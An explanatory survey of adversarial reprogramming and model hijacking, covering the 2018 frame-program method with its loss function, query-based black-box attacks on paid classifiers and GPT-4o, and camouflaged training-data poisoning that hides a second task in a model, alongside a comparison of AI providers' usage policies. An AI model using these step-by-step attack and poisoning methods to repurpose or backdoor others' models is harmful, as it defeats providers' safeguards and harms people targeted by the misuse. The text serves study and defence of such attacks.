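# Misuse of repurposed AI systems against their providers' rules, and how it can be detected or prevented

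## What does it mean to repurpose an AI system against its provider's rules?

Repurposing an AI system means making it do a task other than the one its provider intends or allows. Someone might get a chatbot to write scam emails, or get a photo-sorting service to read captchas, the distorted letters and picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. Researchers first described the problem in 2018, in programs that recognise images. Most practical concern is now about language models, which companies sell as general services with a published list of forbidden uses.

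### Models, weights and the people involved

A classifier takes in one item, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. The image classifiers in the 2018 research chose among 1,000 labels, such as "white shark" and "ostrich", from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and returns text, such as an answer, a translation or a computer program. Many language models now also work as agents, meaning their output can operate a browser or other software.

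Both kinds of model are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that depend on stored numbers called weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in small steps until its outputs on a large set of examples are right. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model further to fit it to a new task, but a customer of an online service usually has no copy. The customer sends an input, or query, through the provider's interface and reads the output. Security researchers call this black-box access, and they call it white-box access if an attacker can also see the weights.

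The provider is the body that offers the model, and a deployer is a business that builds a product on it. If a bank runs its help desk on another company's language model, for instance, the bank is the deployer and its customers are the end users. Providers' acceptable-use rules, their published lists of forbidden uses, can bind both groups. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, applies to everyone who submits inputs, including developers, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company and the end users of other firms' products. Under such a policy, either the bank or its customer can break the rules, and the provider may have no direct dealings with the customer.

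### The concern as researchers first stated it

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made classifiers trained on ImageNet count squares, read handwritten digits and sort small pictures from another collection. They added one fixed pattern, which they called an adversarial program, to every input without changing the classifier's weights. They then used the classifier's existing labels to stand for the new answers, so "ostrich" meant ten squares. They named the technique adversarial reprogramming.

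Earlier attacks on image classifiers mostly tried to cause errors, such as making a self-driving car react to a stop sign that isn't there. Reprogramming makes the model do useful work for the attacker, who doesn't need to know the right answers beforehand. Elsayed and colleagues compared it to parasitic computing, an older trick that exploits the rules of network communication to make other people's computers solve a problem.

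They listed three possible consequences: theft of computing power from public services, AI assistants turned into spies or spam bots, and the use of machine-learning services for tasks that violate their providers' ethical principles. In their example of theft, an attacker uses the classifier in a cloud photo service to solve captchas and so open spam accounts. They called the third consequence "a major danger beyond the computational theft". Acceptable-use rules are the closest thing providers have today to a code of ethics for their services.

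In 2018 this was conjecture. The paper contains no forbidden task and leaves text, audio and video to future research. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) soon extended the method to programs that sort text, with black-box as well as white-box access. It repeats the warning about theft and codes of ethics, but its own tasks are ones like sorting surnames by language of origin. In 2020, Tsai, Chen and Ho repurposed two commercial image services for medical imaging at a cost of less than 24 dollars, according to Shepherd's summary of the early research, *Three Paper Thursday*.

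These experiments showed that a model can do work its provider never planned, sometimes cheaply and without access to the weights. But a provider would probably not object much to counting squares, and the idea that models could also be repurposed for forbidden work was still an inference. People have since repurposed language models this way by a simpler method, asking for forbidden work in ordinary words.

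### Theft and forbidden tasks are different harms

Theft of computing costs the provider roughly the price of the computation used. Elsayed and colleagues point out that once an attacker has made an adversarial program, the attacker only has to store it and add it to the data, and the target network does most of the computation. If the attacker pays the normal price for each query, the provider loses little or nothing.

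Paying for an AI system does not make a forbidden task permissible. A fraudster with a paid subscription who has a chatbot write scam emails has stolen nothing from the provider, and each email may cost almost nothing to generate, but the emails harm the people who receive them and involve the provider in something it rejects. The size of a customer's bill is therefore a poor measure of how serious the misuse is, and a defence that only meters usage would address theft but not this larger danger.

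The two harms can occur together, as in the captcha example, where the attacker takes computing power and also produces spam accounts. A more current case is distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's outputs. It looks like theft of the capability that the provider paid to develop, but in its *Usage policies* (2026) OpenAI also justifies restricting it on safety grounds, because the new model can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. That reason seems right, although the restriction covers only models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own models or services, which suggests that competition matters too.

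### What three large providers forbid

Anthropic's current rules took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's on November 20, 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and was last revised on December 17, 2024. Google announced a refresh in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, promising simpler language and no new policies.

On the gravest matters the three companies agree. All of them forbid:

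- sexual abuse material involving children, and intimate images of people who have not consented
- help for terrorism or violent extremism, and the promotion or facilitation of self-harm
- fraud, spam and deceptive impersonation
- malicious attacks on other people's computer systems
- tracking or profiling people without their permission
- deception aimed at elections or other democratic processes

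The companies also all want a human involved in high-stakes decisions about individuals, in areas such as employment, insurance and housing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed on this. It requires that a qualified person review the decision and that the individual be told AI played a part. Where the law allows, it waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim.

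All three companies also forbid getting around their safeguards. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model produces what its safeguards should prevent. Google gives the example of manipulating a model to violate Google's policies. An attempt can therefore break the rules even if it causes no harm. OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who tests its models without permission may be in breach too.

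The differences are larger than the common core might suggest.

| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Forbids development and design, with a list running from explosives to targeting software | Forbids development, procurement and use, including of conventional weapons | Does not name weapons; bans on illegal activity and violence cover part of the ground |
| Politics | Forbids deceiving voters, suppressing turnout and disrupting elections | Forbids political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference | Forbids misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |
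| Sexually explicit content | Forbids it | Has no general ban for adults; forbids sexual violence and non-consensual content | Forbids it, with pornography as the example |
| Policing and criminal justice | Forbids making or suggesting decisions | Requires OpenAI's approval for law enforcement uses | Has no specific rule |
| Training other models on outputs | Forbids it without authorisation | Forbids it for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Has no rule in this policy |
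| Exceptions | Adjusted safeguards for vetted users in cybersecurity and life sciences; tailored contracts for some governments | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where public benefit substantially outweighs harm |

Providers' rules on political campaigning differ. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* says the company bans campaign messages produced or distributed at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. An honest campaign that used OpenAI's models to produce ten thousand leaflets in different versions would break its rules. Google's policy doesn't forbid this, and Anthropic's current rules focus on deception and interference.

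Some of the differences are probably matters of drafting. Google's general ban on facilitating illegal activity covers much of what the other two companies list separately, so Google doesn't permit building a bomb just because it has no specific rule on weapons. The longer lists partly reflect misuse that providers have seen. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered its scattered rules on deceptive campaigns into one section after finding state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms running fake accounts and news sites with Claude.

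### One intended task, or none

An ImageNet classifier is meant only to label photographs. Using it for any other task is repurposing, whether or not it does harm. The provider can in principle recognise this without making an ethical judgement, for example by noticing that the inputs are handwritten digits inside a patterned frame instead of photographs.

A general language model has no single intended task. People use the same model to write a sonnet, fix a program or summarise a contract, so a new kind of request is not by itself evidence of misuse. Misuse of such a model is whatever the provider's rules define as misuse, and the word "repurposing" means little until the provider has written those rules.

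The boundary therefore moves when the provider rewrites its rules. OpenAI said in February 2021 that it did not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, but its current policy contains no such ban. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 revision ended a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Even if the model stayed the same, such a change would make a previously forbidden request potentially allowed.

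Whether a use breaks the provider's rules can also depend on facts the model never receives. Anthropic forbids searching for weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorisation, but permits it with authorisation if the work is otherwise legal. A hired security tester and an attacker could therefore send the same prompt. Anthropic also states that an output blocked by its automatic safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation.

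OpenAI once had more of this context. Until autumn 2022 it reviewed developers' applications and required developers to register them, so that it had a declared purpose to compare with the actual use. According to OpenAI's own changelog, the company dropped the wait for approval in October 2022 and registration in November, and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. That made building on its models easier. It also meant that OpenAI had to infer more about purpose from the traffic itself. (The 2026 rules bring back prior approval for a few cases, among them national security work and platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.)

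Products built on general models fall somewhere in between. The bank's help desk has an intended task even though the model underneath has none. A customer who asks it for a cake recipe is using it for something other than that task but breaks no provider's rule. If the bank lets the same assistant refuse loans with no human review, it is using the product as it intended but breaking the provider's rules. A test for off-task use therefore will not reliably identify forbidden use, or the reverse.

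### The routes to a forbidden task

People can get an AI system to do a task its provider forbids in several ways, and may combine them. Researchers call repurposing a model through its outputs or its training data "model hijacking".

| Route | What the misuser does | What the misuser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Adds an adversarial program to every query, leaving the weights untouched | The ability to send queries; sight of the weights makes the work easier |
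| Outputs | Reads more from the model's answers than the provider meant them to convey | The ability to send queries, and a way to decode the answers |
| Training data | Tampers with the examples from which the model learns, so that it also performs the attacker's task | A way to get data into the training set |
| Instructions | Asks a general model for forbidden work, openly, under a pretext or with a jailbreak | An account and ordinary language |
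| Access obtained by fraud | Gets in with stolen payment details, a new account after a ban or an unauthorised reseller | A gap in the provider's checks on its customers |

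## How can inputs alone make a model do a different task?

A customer who can't change a classifier's weights still has almost complete control over its input. Some ImageNet classifiers take colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so each input consists of about 268,000 numbers. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker sets most of those numbers to fixed values that steer the model towards a new task, and uses the small remainder for that task's data.

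### The 2018 method step by step

The simplest task that Elsayed and colleagues tried was counting squares. They generated images 36 pixels wide and high, each with one to ten white squares placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. Inside a 299-pixel picture, such an image takes up about 1.4% of the area. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Place the small image in the middle of an empty picture of the size that the classifier expects. Call the result X.
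2. Add the adversarial program P, a coloured pattern that fills the frame around the small image. The classifier's input is X + P.
3. Send this input to the classifier and read off the most probable label.
4. Translate the label with a fixed table. The first ten ImageNet labels stand for the ten possible counts, so "tench" means one square, "goldfish" two and "white shark" three.

The table is arbitrary. The attacker fixes it beforehand and then looks for a P that makes the answers come out right. The program has the form

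P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. M, the mask, is a grid of the same size that holds zeros where the small image sits and ones everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry, which leaves the program blank in the middle. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the range of pixel values that these classifiers accept. (The mask only makes the pictures easier to interpret. The method doesn't need it.)

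To find W, the attacker needs a set of example images with known answers. Elsayed and colleagues adjusted W to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

−log Pr(h(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²

Here y is the right answer, h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and Pr is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The first term is 4.6 if the probability is 1% and 0.1 if it is 90%. The second term is a small constant λ times the sum of the squares of all entries in W. It discourages extreme patterns that fit the examples but fail on new images.

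The search works like ordinary training. To train a network, a developer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker does the same with the pixels of the frame and leaves the weights unchanged. The calculated slopes, one for each pixel value, make up the input gradient. Calculating it exactly requires the weights, so the 2018 attack was a white-box attack.

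Finding a program took a lot of computation, though using one requires almost none from the attacker. To make the classifier Inception V3 count squares, the search ran for 100,000 steps of 200 images each, or 20 million image passes.

### Why the model must be nonlinear

Adding the same pattern to every image can change a model's task only if the model is nonlinear. If the input consists of the data x and the program p, a linear model's score is a weighted sum, a·x + b·p, in which the weights a and b are fixed. Changing the program changes b·p by the same amount for every image. That can shift the scores towards one label for all images, but the data still affect the score only through a·x, as before.

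Many neural networks contain nonlinear units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit calculates max(0, 2x + 3p), where x comes from the data and lies between 0 and 1, and p comes from the frame. If p is 0, the output is 2x, which varies with the data. If p is −1, then 2x − 3 is negative for every possible x, so the output is always 0 and the frame has switched the unit off. In a network with many such units, a frame can determine which of the existing calculations contribute to the answer, though the effect is much less tidy in a deep network.

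### Results on six image classifiers

Elsayed and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet. Each of the attacker's tasks had ten possible answers, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Attacker's task | Lowest accuracy of the six | Highest accuracy of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| Reading handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) | 95.0% | 97.5% |
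| Sorting small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Reading digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| Reading digits, with untrained versions of the networks | 10.3% | 93.3% |

The digit results come from images that were not used to find the program, so the program had not just memorised its examples. Programs that were smaller, fainter or hidden inside an ordinary photograph also worked, but with lower accuracy. One model had been given standard training against adversarial inputs, which barely helped it resist reprogramming.

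The results don't fit well with the idea that reprogramming works by reusing what the classifier has learned about pictures. Classifying CIFAR-10's photographs of everyday objects is the closest of these tasks to ImageNet, yet it gave the worst results, about what a plain network with no special structure for images would achieve. Shuffling the pixels of the digits made them unlike digits or anything in a photograph, but accuracy hardly changed, and on one network it rose from 95.3% to 96.9%.

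### Why one pattern can work for every image

*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation based on the input gradient. Each example image i has its own loss gradient gᵢ over the pixels of the frame, and g is the average of these gradients. If the loss is roughly linear, adding a program δ changes the average loss by about δ·g, which is the program's value at each pixel times the average slope there, summed over all the pixels.

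Each value in δ has to lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is therefore −1 wherever the average slope is positive and +1 wherever it is negative, or

δ* = −sign(g)

The loss then falls by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For example, if g is (0.3, −0.2), the best program is (−1, 1) and the loss falls by 0.5.

More pixels in the frame make this sum larger. So does agreement between the images, which Zheng and colleagues measure with a number they call gradient alignment:

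r = ‖g‖₁ ÷ (the average of ‖gᵢ‖₁ over all images)

Two images and two pixels are enough to see how it works.

- **Gradients that add up.** Let g₁ = (2, −1) and g₂ = (1, −2). Their average is (1.5, −1.5), which has size 3. Each gradient on its own also has size 3, so r = 1.
- **Gradients that cancel.** Let g₁ = (2, −1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Each again has size 3, but their average is (0, 0), so r = 0. Any change that helps with one image does equal harm with the other.

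If the attacker could make a separate program for every image, the loss would fall by the average of ‖gᵢ‖₁. The number r is the share of that reduction the attacker still gets when all the images have to use the same program.

For r to equal 1, no pixel can have a positive slope for one image and a negative slope for another. Zheng and colleagues also say that gradients at right angles to each other are enough, which is wrong in general. Their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), does give 1, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles and give 0.5.

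Gradient alignment also helps explain why linear models resist being repurposed. In a linear model with two classes and a single score, the gradients for the two classes over the frame always point in exactly opposite directions, so they cancel, and the attacker can improve results on one class only by worsening them on the other.

The straight-line assumption is strong, because a program can push every pixel to its limit. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues took many small steps instead of one big step to −sign(g), recalculating the gradient each time.

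#### The fourteen tasks

They tested the theory on 14 combinations of model and task, using two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and EfficientNet, and a small digit reader called CWNet. The table gives r before and after the search for a program.

| What the model was trained on | Attacker's task | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% and 98.1% | 0.18–0.19 | 0.19–0.21 |
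| ImageNet | Arabic digits (MNIST) | 90.1% and 90.6% | 0.18–0.29 | 0.19–0.20 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 photographs (AlexNet only) | 46.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 45.3% and 49.1% | 0.15–0.16 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 19.1% and 21.8% | 0.92–0.93 | 0.05 |
| Nothing (random weights) | Either kind of digit | 9.0% to 28.7% | 0.04–0.07 | 0.03–0.06 |

Across the 14 tasks, the correlation between accuracy and r was 0.98 after the search but not statistically significant before it, mainly because of the two attempts to make models that read Chinese digits read Arabic ones. Those two had by far the highest r at the start but were among the worst failures, so an attacker who chose targets by their initial r would have picked the wrong models. Zheng and colleagues note that, without a program, the model puts nearly all the new images into one or a few classes,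 which makes the early gradients uninformative.

That limits what r is good for. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that a correlation with alignment after reprogramming is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. The objection seems right. By the time r is informative, the attacker already has a program and can just measure its accuracy. Gradient alignment helps to explain why reprogramming worked or failed, but the evidence doesn't support it as a forecast. (*Everyone's a little bit racist*, a 2026 paper about a rival attack, still cites the link between alignment and success without this qualification.)

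Zheng and colleagues had expected the switch from Chinese to Arabic digits to be easy, since both tasks involve reading digits. In the cleanest comparison, AlexNet could be reprogrammed to read Arabic digits with 90.1% accuracy after training on ImageNet, but only 21.8% after training on Chinese digits. Their explanation is that a network trained on a small, simple dataset computes a simple function, however large the network is, which leaves little for a program to exploit. If this holds more widely, the broadly trained models that are most useful as general services are also the easiest to reprogram, and providers cannot judge the risk well from how similar the two tasks are.

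Frame size also affected accuracy. When the researchers shrank the frame from 224 to 64 pixels across, EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.6% on Arabic digits and from 98.1% to 89.9% on Chinese digits. They call frame size a much more marginal factor than alignment, which is fair for the Chinese digits but less so for the Arabic digits, where accuracy fell by 20 points.

### Does the model need any training?

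Networks with random weights did badly in nearly all the early experiments. In the 2018 tests, five of the six untrained networks classified digits with accuracies between 10% and 45%, but the sixth, a ResNet with 50 layers, reached 93%. That exception weakens the case that training is what makes a model reprogrammable, and Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the failures might have a mundane cause, such as badly scaled weights.

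Englert and Lazić proved that networks with random weights can be reprogrammed almost perfectly, under fairly narrow conditions. The network has two layers of weights with k ReLU units between them, and this width k is no greater than d, the number of input values. The attacker's task is an idealised version of telling two black-and-white images apart. Each class has a template of d plus or minus signs, and the two templates are exact opposites. Each example is a copy of its class's template in which every sign has been flipped independently with probability ½ − τ. A smaller τ makes the examples more like coin flips and the task harder.

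The theorem assumes that as d grows, the difficulty, 1/τ, also grows but more slowly than √k, and the overall scale of the data grows more slowly than d/√k. Under these conditions, for any expected accuracy below 100%, there is a program that reaches it once d is large enough.

The proof constructs that program by sorting the network's units into those whose output helps with the new task and those whose output hurts. The program adds nothing to the input of a helpful unit. It adds a large negative number to the input of an unhelpful one, which reduces that unit's contribution, much as p = −1 did in the earlier example. Finding such a program means solving k equations in d unknowns, and there is always a solution because k is no greater than d. The attacker has to know the network's weights to write the equations.

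Real image classifiers have many more layers, so Englert and Lazić also tested six of them. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, and its default settings leave the numbers unchanged. Englert and Lazić therefore set the averages by passing one batch of 50 random-noise pictures through each network, and then froze everything. They also stretched the digit over the whole picture and blended it with the program, at a weight of about 4.6%, instead of putting it in a frame. The untrained networks then read digits with accuracies from 72.0% to 91.8%.

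So poor scaling probably caused much of the earlier failure. Training still seems to help, since the ImageNet networks of 2018 scored between 95.0% and 97.5% on the same digits, but it isn't essential for a task this easy. The untrained networks gave broadly similar results on two harder collections, small grey pictures of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters, though accuracy was lower in several cases. Englert and Lazić didn't try colour photographs such as CIFAR-10.

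Training can make reprogramming impossible. In a second theorem, Englert and Lazić consider two-layer networks trained indefinitely on data whose two classes are very cleanly separated. For about half of the possible templates, no program does better than guessing once d is large. They leave open whether long training has this effect in real networks. The general theory is still unfinished, and *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* took it up again in November 2026.

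### Programs for text

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the method needs a different kind of program for text. Neekhara and colleagues used a substitution table that replaces each word or letter of the attacker's text with one that the target classifier knows. Each replacement depends on five words or letters, the one being replaced and four neighbours. In one example, the target classifier sorts questions by topic, and the attacker wants to sort surnames by language. The table turns "Murphy" into a meaningless string that includes "world", "city" and "university". The classifier labels this string as a question about a location, which the attacker interprets as "Scottish".

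The attack was tested on 15 combinations of model, original task and attacker's task. With access to the weights, accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.7%. A second version treated the same models as black boxes that returned only a label. It adjusted the table by trial and error, with a reward for each right answer, and accuracy ranged from 68.6% to 95.0%.

To test whether the substitution table alone could explain the results, the researchers trained a one-layer network, about as simple as the table, to sort the surnames directly. It reached 72%, against 97% or more for the reprogrammed classifiers in the white-box tests, so most of the skill evidently came from the target model rather than the table.

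The new task can use a different kind of data from the original. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021), each word becomes a small coloured patch, and the patches are laid side by side to form a picture. ImageNet classifiers could then sort texts by sentiment or topic, and could also sort DNA sequences. On several of the six tasks, they beat classifiers trained from scratch on word frequencies. A provider that offers only image recognition therefore can't assume that customers use it only for that purpose.

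### Reprogramming through a paid interface

Most of these attacks require white-box access. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, got round this by estimating the gradient from queries. The attacker sends an image with the current program and works out the loss from the probabilities that come back. The attacker then changes the program slightly in a random direction and sends the same image again. If the loss drops from 2.00 to 1.98 after a change of size 0.01, the slope in that direction is about −2, and it makes sense to move that way. Written out, the estimate from one random direction U is

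b × [f(W + βU) − f(W)] ÷ β × U

where f is the loss, β is the size of the small change and b is a scaling constant. A single direction says little about a pattern with hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, so the attacker averages the estimates from q directions. That takes q + 1 queries for each image at each step, nearly all of them slight variations on one another, which may give a provider something to detect.

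With classifiers that they ran themselves, Tsai and colleagues lost little accuracy by giving up the weights. A reprogrammed ResNet sorted brain scans of people with and without autism with 70.3% accuracy as a black box and 73.0% as a white box. For telling types of skin lesion apart, the figures were 81.7% and 82.1%. (They presented the method as a help to medical researchers with little data, a perfectly legitimate use.)

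They then turned to two commercial services. Clarifai sold ready-made classifiers for spotting gore, drugs and nudity. Microsoft's service trained a model on data the customer uploaded. The researchers used it to train a model to recognize traffic signs, then reprogrammed that model.

| Service and original task | Attacker's task | q | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.2% | $3.72 |
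| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.8% | $20.46 |
| Clarifai, explicit images | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.7% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.3% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Diabetic eye disease | 25 | 26,400 | 72.8% | $31.68 |

The often-quoted figure of less than 24 dollars is the price of reprogramming one service for the autism task, and the eye-disease task cost more. These amounts cover finding the program, and each later use adds the cost of another query.

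The 67% accuracy on the autism data is a real gain over guessing, which would score around 50% because about half of the people in the data had the condition. A network trained from scratch on the same small dataset also scored around 50%. Even so, 67% is too low for diagnosing patients. The eye-disease result is weaker, because a ResNet that Tsai and colleagues trained from scratch on twice as many images scored 73.4%, slightly better than the reprogrammed service.

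The price was also low because the search was short. Microsoft charged 2 dollars per thousand queries, and the query counts work out to a single pass over 930 training images. At that rate, the 20 million image passes used to train the square-counting program in 2018 would have cost 40,000 dollars, not counting the extra queries needed to estimate gradients. The black-box experiments covered only small tasks and reached modest accuracy, so they don't show that black-box reprogramming is cheap in general.

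### What happens with a general model

The services of 2020 were narrow classifiers. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles text and images. The task was to sort satellite pictures into ten kinds of land, with 160 labelled pictures for training. They compared Tsai and colleagues' method with BlackVIP, a later refinement of it, and also ran both on LLaVA, an openly available model that handles text and images, and on a Clarifai classifier.

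| Model | Plain request, no program | Tsai and colleagues' method | BlackVIP | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% ($14.60) | 59.1% ($72.20) | 60.1% ($101.00) | 87.2% ($0.30) |
| LLaVA | 40.1% | 34.1% | 39.4% | 73.1% |
| Clarifai | Not possible | 68.1% ($48.10) | 72.1% ($67.30) | 83.2% ($0.20) |

Spending $101 on queries to GPT-4o improved performance by 0.7 percentage points. Both older methods made LLaVA perform worse. The Clarifai classifier could still be reprogrammed the old way, reaching 72.1% accuracy on a task where guessing gives about 10%, so the difference seems to come from the kind of model rather than the year.

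Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4o is too robust for small changes to the input to matter much. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mentions the pattern added to a photograph of a flower but still identifies the flower correctly. This fits the argument in *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) that the sensitivity that makes networks easy to fool also makes them reprogrammable, so a model that responds less to such patterns should be harder to reprogram. Another reason may be how the researchers obtained confidence scores. GPT-4o doesn't return class probabilities by default, so they asked it in words to give each class a score between 0 and 1. Those scores are probably too coarse to reveal the tiny differences that these methods use to estimate a gradient.

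Their own method reprograms a surrogate model, the attacker's own stand-in for the target, instead of the service itself. The attacker first sends each training picture to the service once, without any program, and records the scores. The attacker then trains one extra layer on top of the surrogate to imitate those scores, and reprograms the surrogate using exact gradients, which the attacker can calculate for this model. After the first pass the attacker no longer uses the service, and later queries cost nothing.

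The accuracy of 87.2% is 27.8 points above GPT-4o's own, but the surrogate is sorting the pictures, not a reprogrammed GPT-4o. Much of the gain comes from training the surrogate on the labelled pictures. In a separate test of the same land-sorting task, with a different model as the service, a surrogate tuned without any queries reached 80.1% and the full method reached 85.7%, so using the service added 5.6 points.

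Zhang and colleagues reported the most striking saving in queries in a separate experiment on sorting photographs of flowers. The service was CLIP, an older OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Their method needed about 10³ calls, compared with about 10⁸ for BlackVIP, and accuracy rose from 70.6% to 86.6%. But the method depends on a good surrogate. On photographs of food, the surrogate scored only 68.8%, while CLIP scored 85.9% when used directly.

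The baseline may be the most useful result in the GPT-4o experiment for an attacker. The researchers got 59.4% by listing the ten kinds of land in a prompt and asking for a score for each, with no program and no training. Anyone who can describe a new task can get a model that follows written instructions to attempt it.

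## How can a model be hijacked through its outputs or its training data?

Model hijacking works through a model's training data or its outputs, whereas adversarial reprogramming works through its inputs. One version of hijacking requires no change to the inputs.

### Teaching a model a second task in secret

Salem, Backes and Zhang introduced hijacking through training data in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021). Their attacker knows nothing about the model but can add examples to its training data. Some model owners collect data from outsiders, for example in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model.

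Suppose the owner wants a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds, such as aeroplanes, cars and frogs, and the attacker wants it to read handwritten digits. The attacker could add pictures of digits to the training data, labelling every 0 "aeroplane", every 1 "car", and so on. The model would learn both tasks, but anyone who looked through the data would notice the digits.

Salem and colleagues therefore disguise them. They train a separate network, the Camouflager, which combines a digit x_h with an ordinary photograph x_o into a new picture x_c. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

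‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

The first term adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between the new picture and the photograph, which keeps the two looking alike. F is a ready-made image network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, describing its content. The second term pulls the new picture's features towards those of the digit. The result looks to a person like a slightly spoiled photograph of a frog, but its features are close to those of a 7.

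The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker fixes a table that pairs each digit with one of the owner's labels.
2. The attacker disguises thousands of digits and adds them, with the paired labels, to the training data.
3. The owner trains the model and offers it to the public.
4. The attacker disguises a new digit, sends it to the model and uses the table to translate the answer back.

The hijacked model classified ordinary photographs with 89.2% accuracy, half a percentage point below a clean model, so the owner's usual tests would show almost nothing wrong. It read disguised digits with 99% accuracy but got only about 10% of plain digits right, the same as guessing, so testing it on plain digits wouldn't reveal the hijacking either.

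A harder test paired the photographs with a collection of celebrity faces, which the model had to sort by make-up, smile and open mouth. These two collections resemble each other more than either resembles digits. Salem and colleagues added a third term that pushes the disguised picture's features away from those of the photograph. Accuracy on the hidden task was then about 74% in one direction and 57% in the other, though the paper is inconsistent about which was which. Accuracy on the owner's task fell by at most 3.8 points.

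The attacker has to supply a lot of data, which is a serious obstacle. The smallest number of disguised digits tested was 10,000, alongside 50,000 genuine photographs, or a sixth of the total. The test with faces used 40,000 disguised pictures, or 44% of the total, and halving that number cut accuracy from 73.7% to 63.2%. The disguised pictures also have visible flaws. An owner would have to be careless to take that much material from one stranger without looking at it, though a company that gathers data automatically might do so.

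### More classes, other kinds of data, fewer examples

In the original attack, the hidden task can't have more classes than the owner's task, because the attacker would run out of labels. Salem and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by sending each picture twice, the second time with a coloured square in the corner, but accuracy fell below 30%.

*CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem by assuming a more powerful attacker, who controls the whole training process. This attacker could be a contractor who trains the model for its owner, or someone who uploads a finished model to a public marketplace. During training, the attacker attaches an extra layer that converts the model's output scores into scores for the hidden task, however many classes that task has. The attacker then removes the layer and keeps it private before handing over the model, which looks like an ordinary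 classifier to everyone else. To perform the hidden task, the attacker passes the model's scores through the private layer.

In most pairings, the hijacked model reached at least 85% of the accuracy of a model trained only for the hidden task, and it kept about 98% of its accuracy on the original task. A digit-recognition model with ten labels did worse when hijacked to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign, reaching a little over 60% of the dedicated model's accuracy.

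He and colleagues also rebuilt the 2021 attack for comparison. When they used it to hide the reading of house numbers in a model for handwritten digits, it reached less than 10% of a dedicated model's accuracy. It worked much better when they hid the reading of handwritten digits in a model for house numbers. They worked from the published description, so some of the failure may be due to their version of the attack. Still, the poor result suggests that the 99% result depends a lot on an easy pairing of tasks.

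The hidden task can involve a different kind of data from the model's original task. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) blended the features of written sentences into photographs. Image classifiers trained on these pictures sorted news articles by topic with 94% to 95% accuracy and predicted the star ratings of reviews with 65% to 68% accuracy. A dedicated text model did only one to four points better. The attack took 5,000 disguised texts, which made up half of the training data in the smallest test. According to He and colleagues, Si and colleagues extended hijacking in 2023 to models that generate text.

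The newest variant targets owners who want to reduce their training costs. Dataset distillation compresses a large collection of pictures into a small synthetic one. It is unrelated to training a model on another model's outputs. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid a task in such a synthetic collection. Models trained on only 50 images per class performed hidden tasks with over 96% accuracy for ten classes and over 64% for 100 classes.

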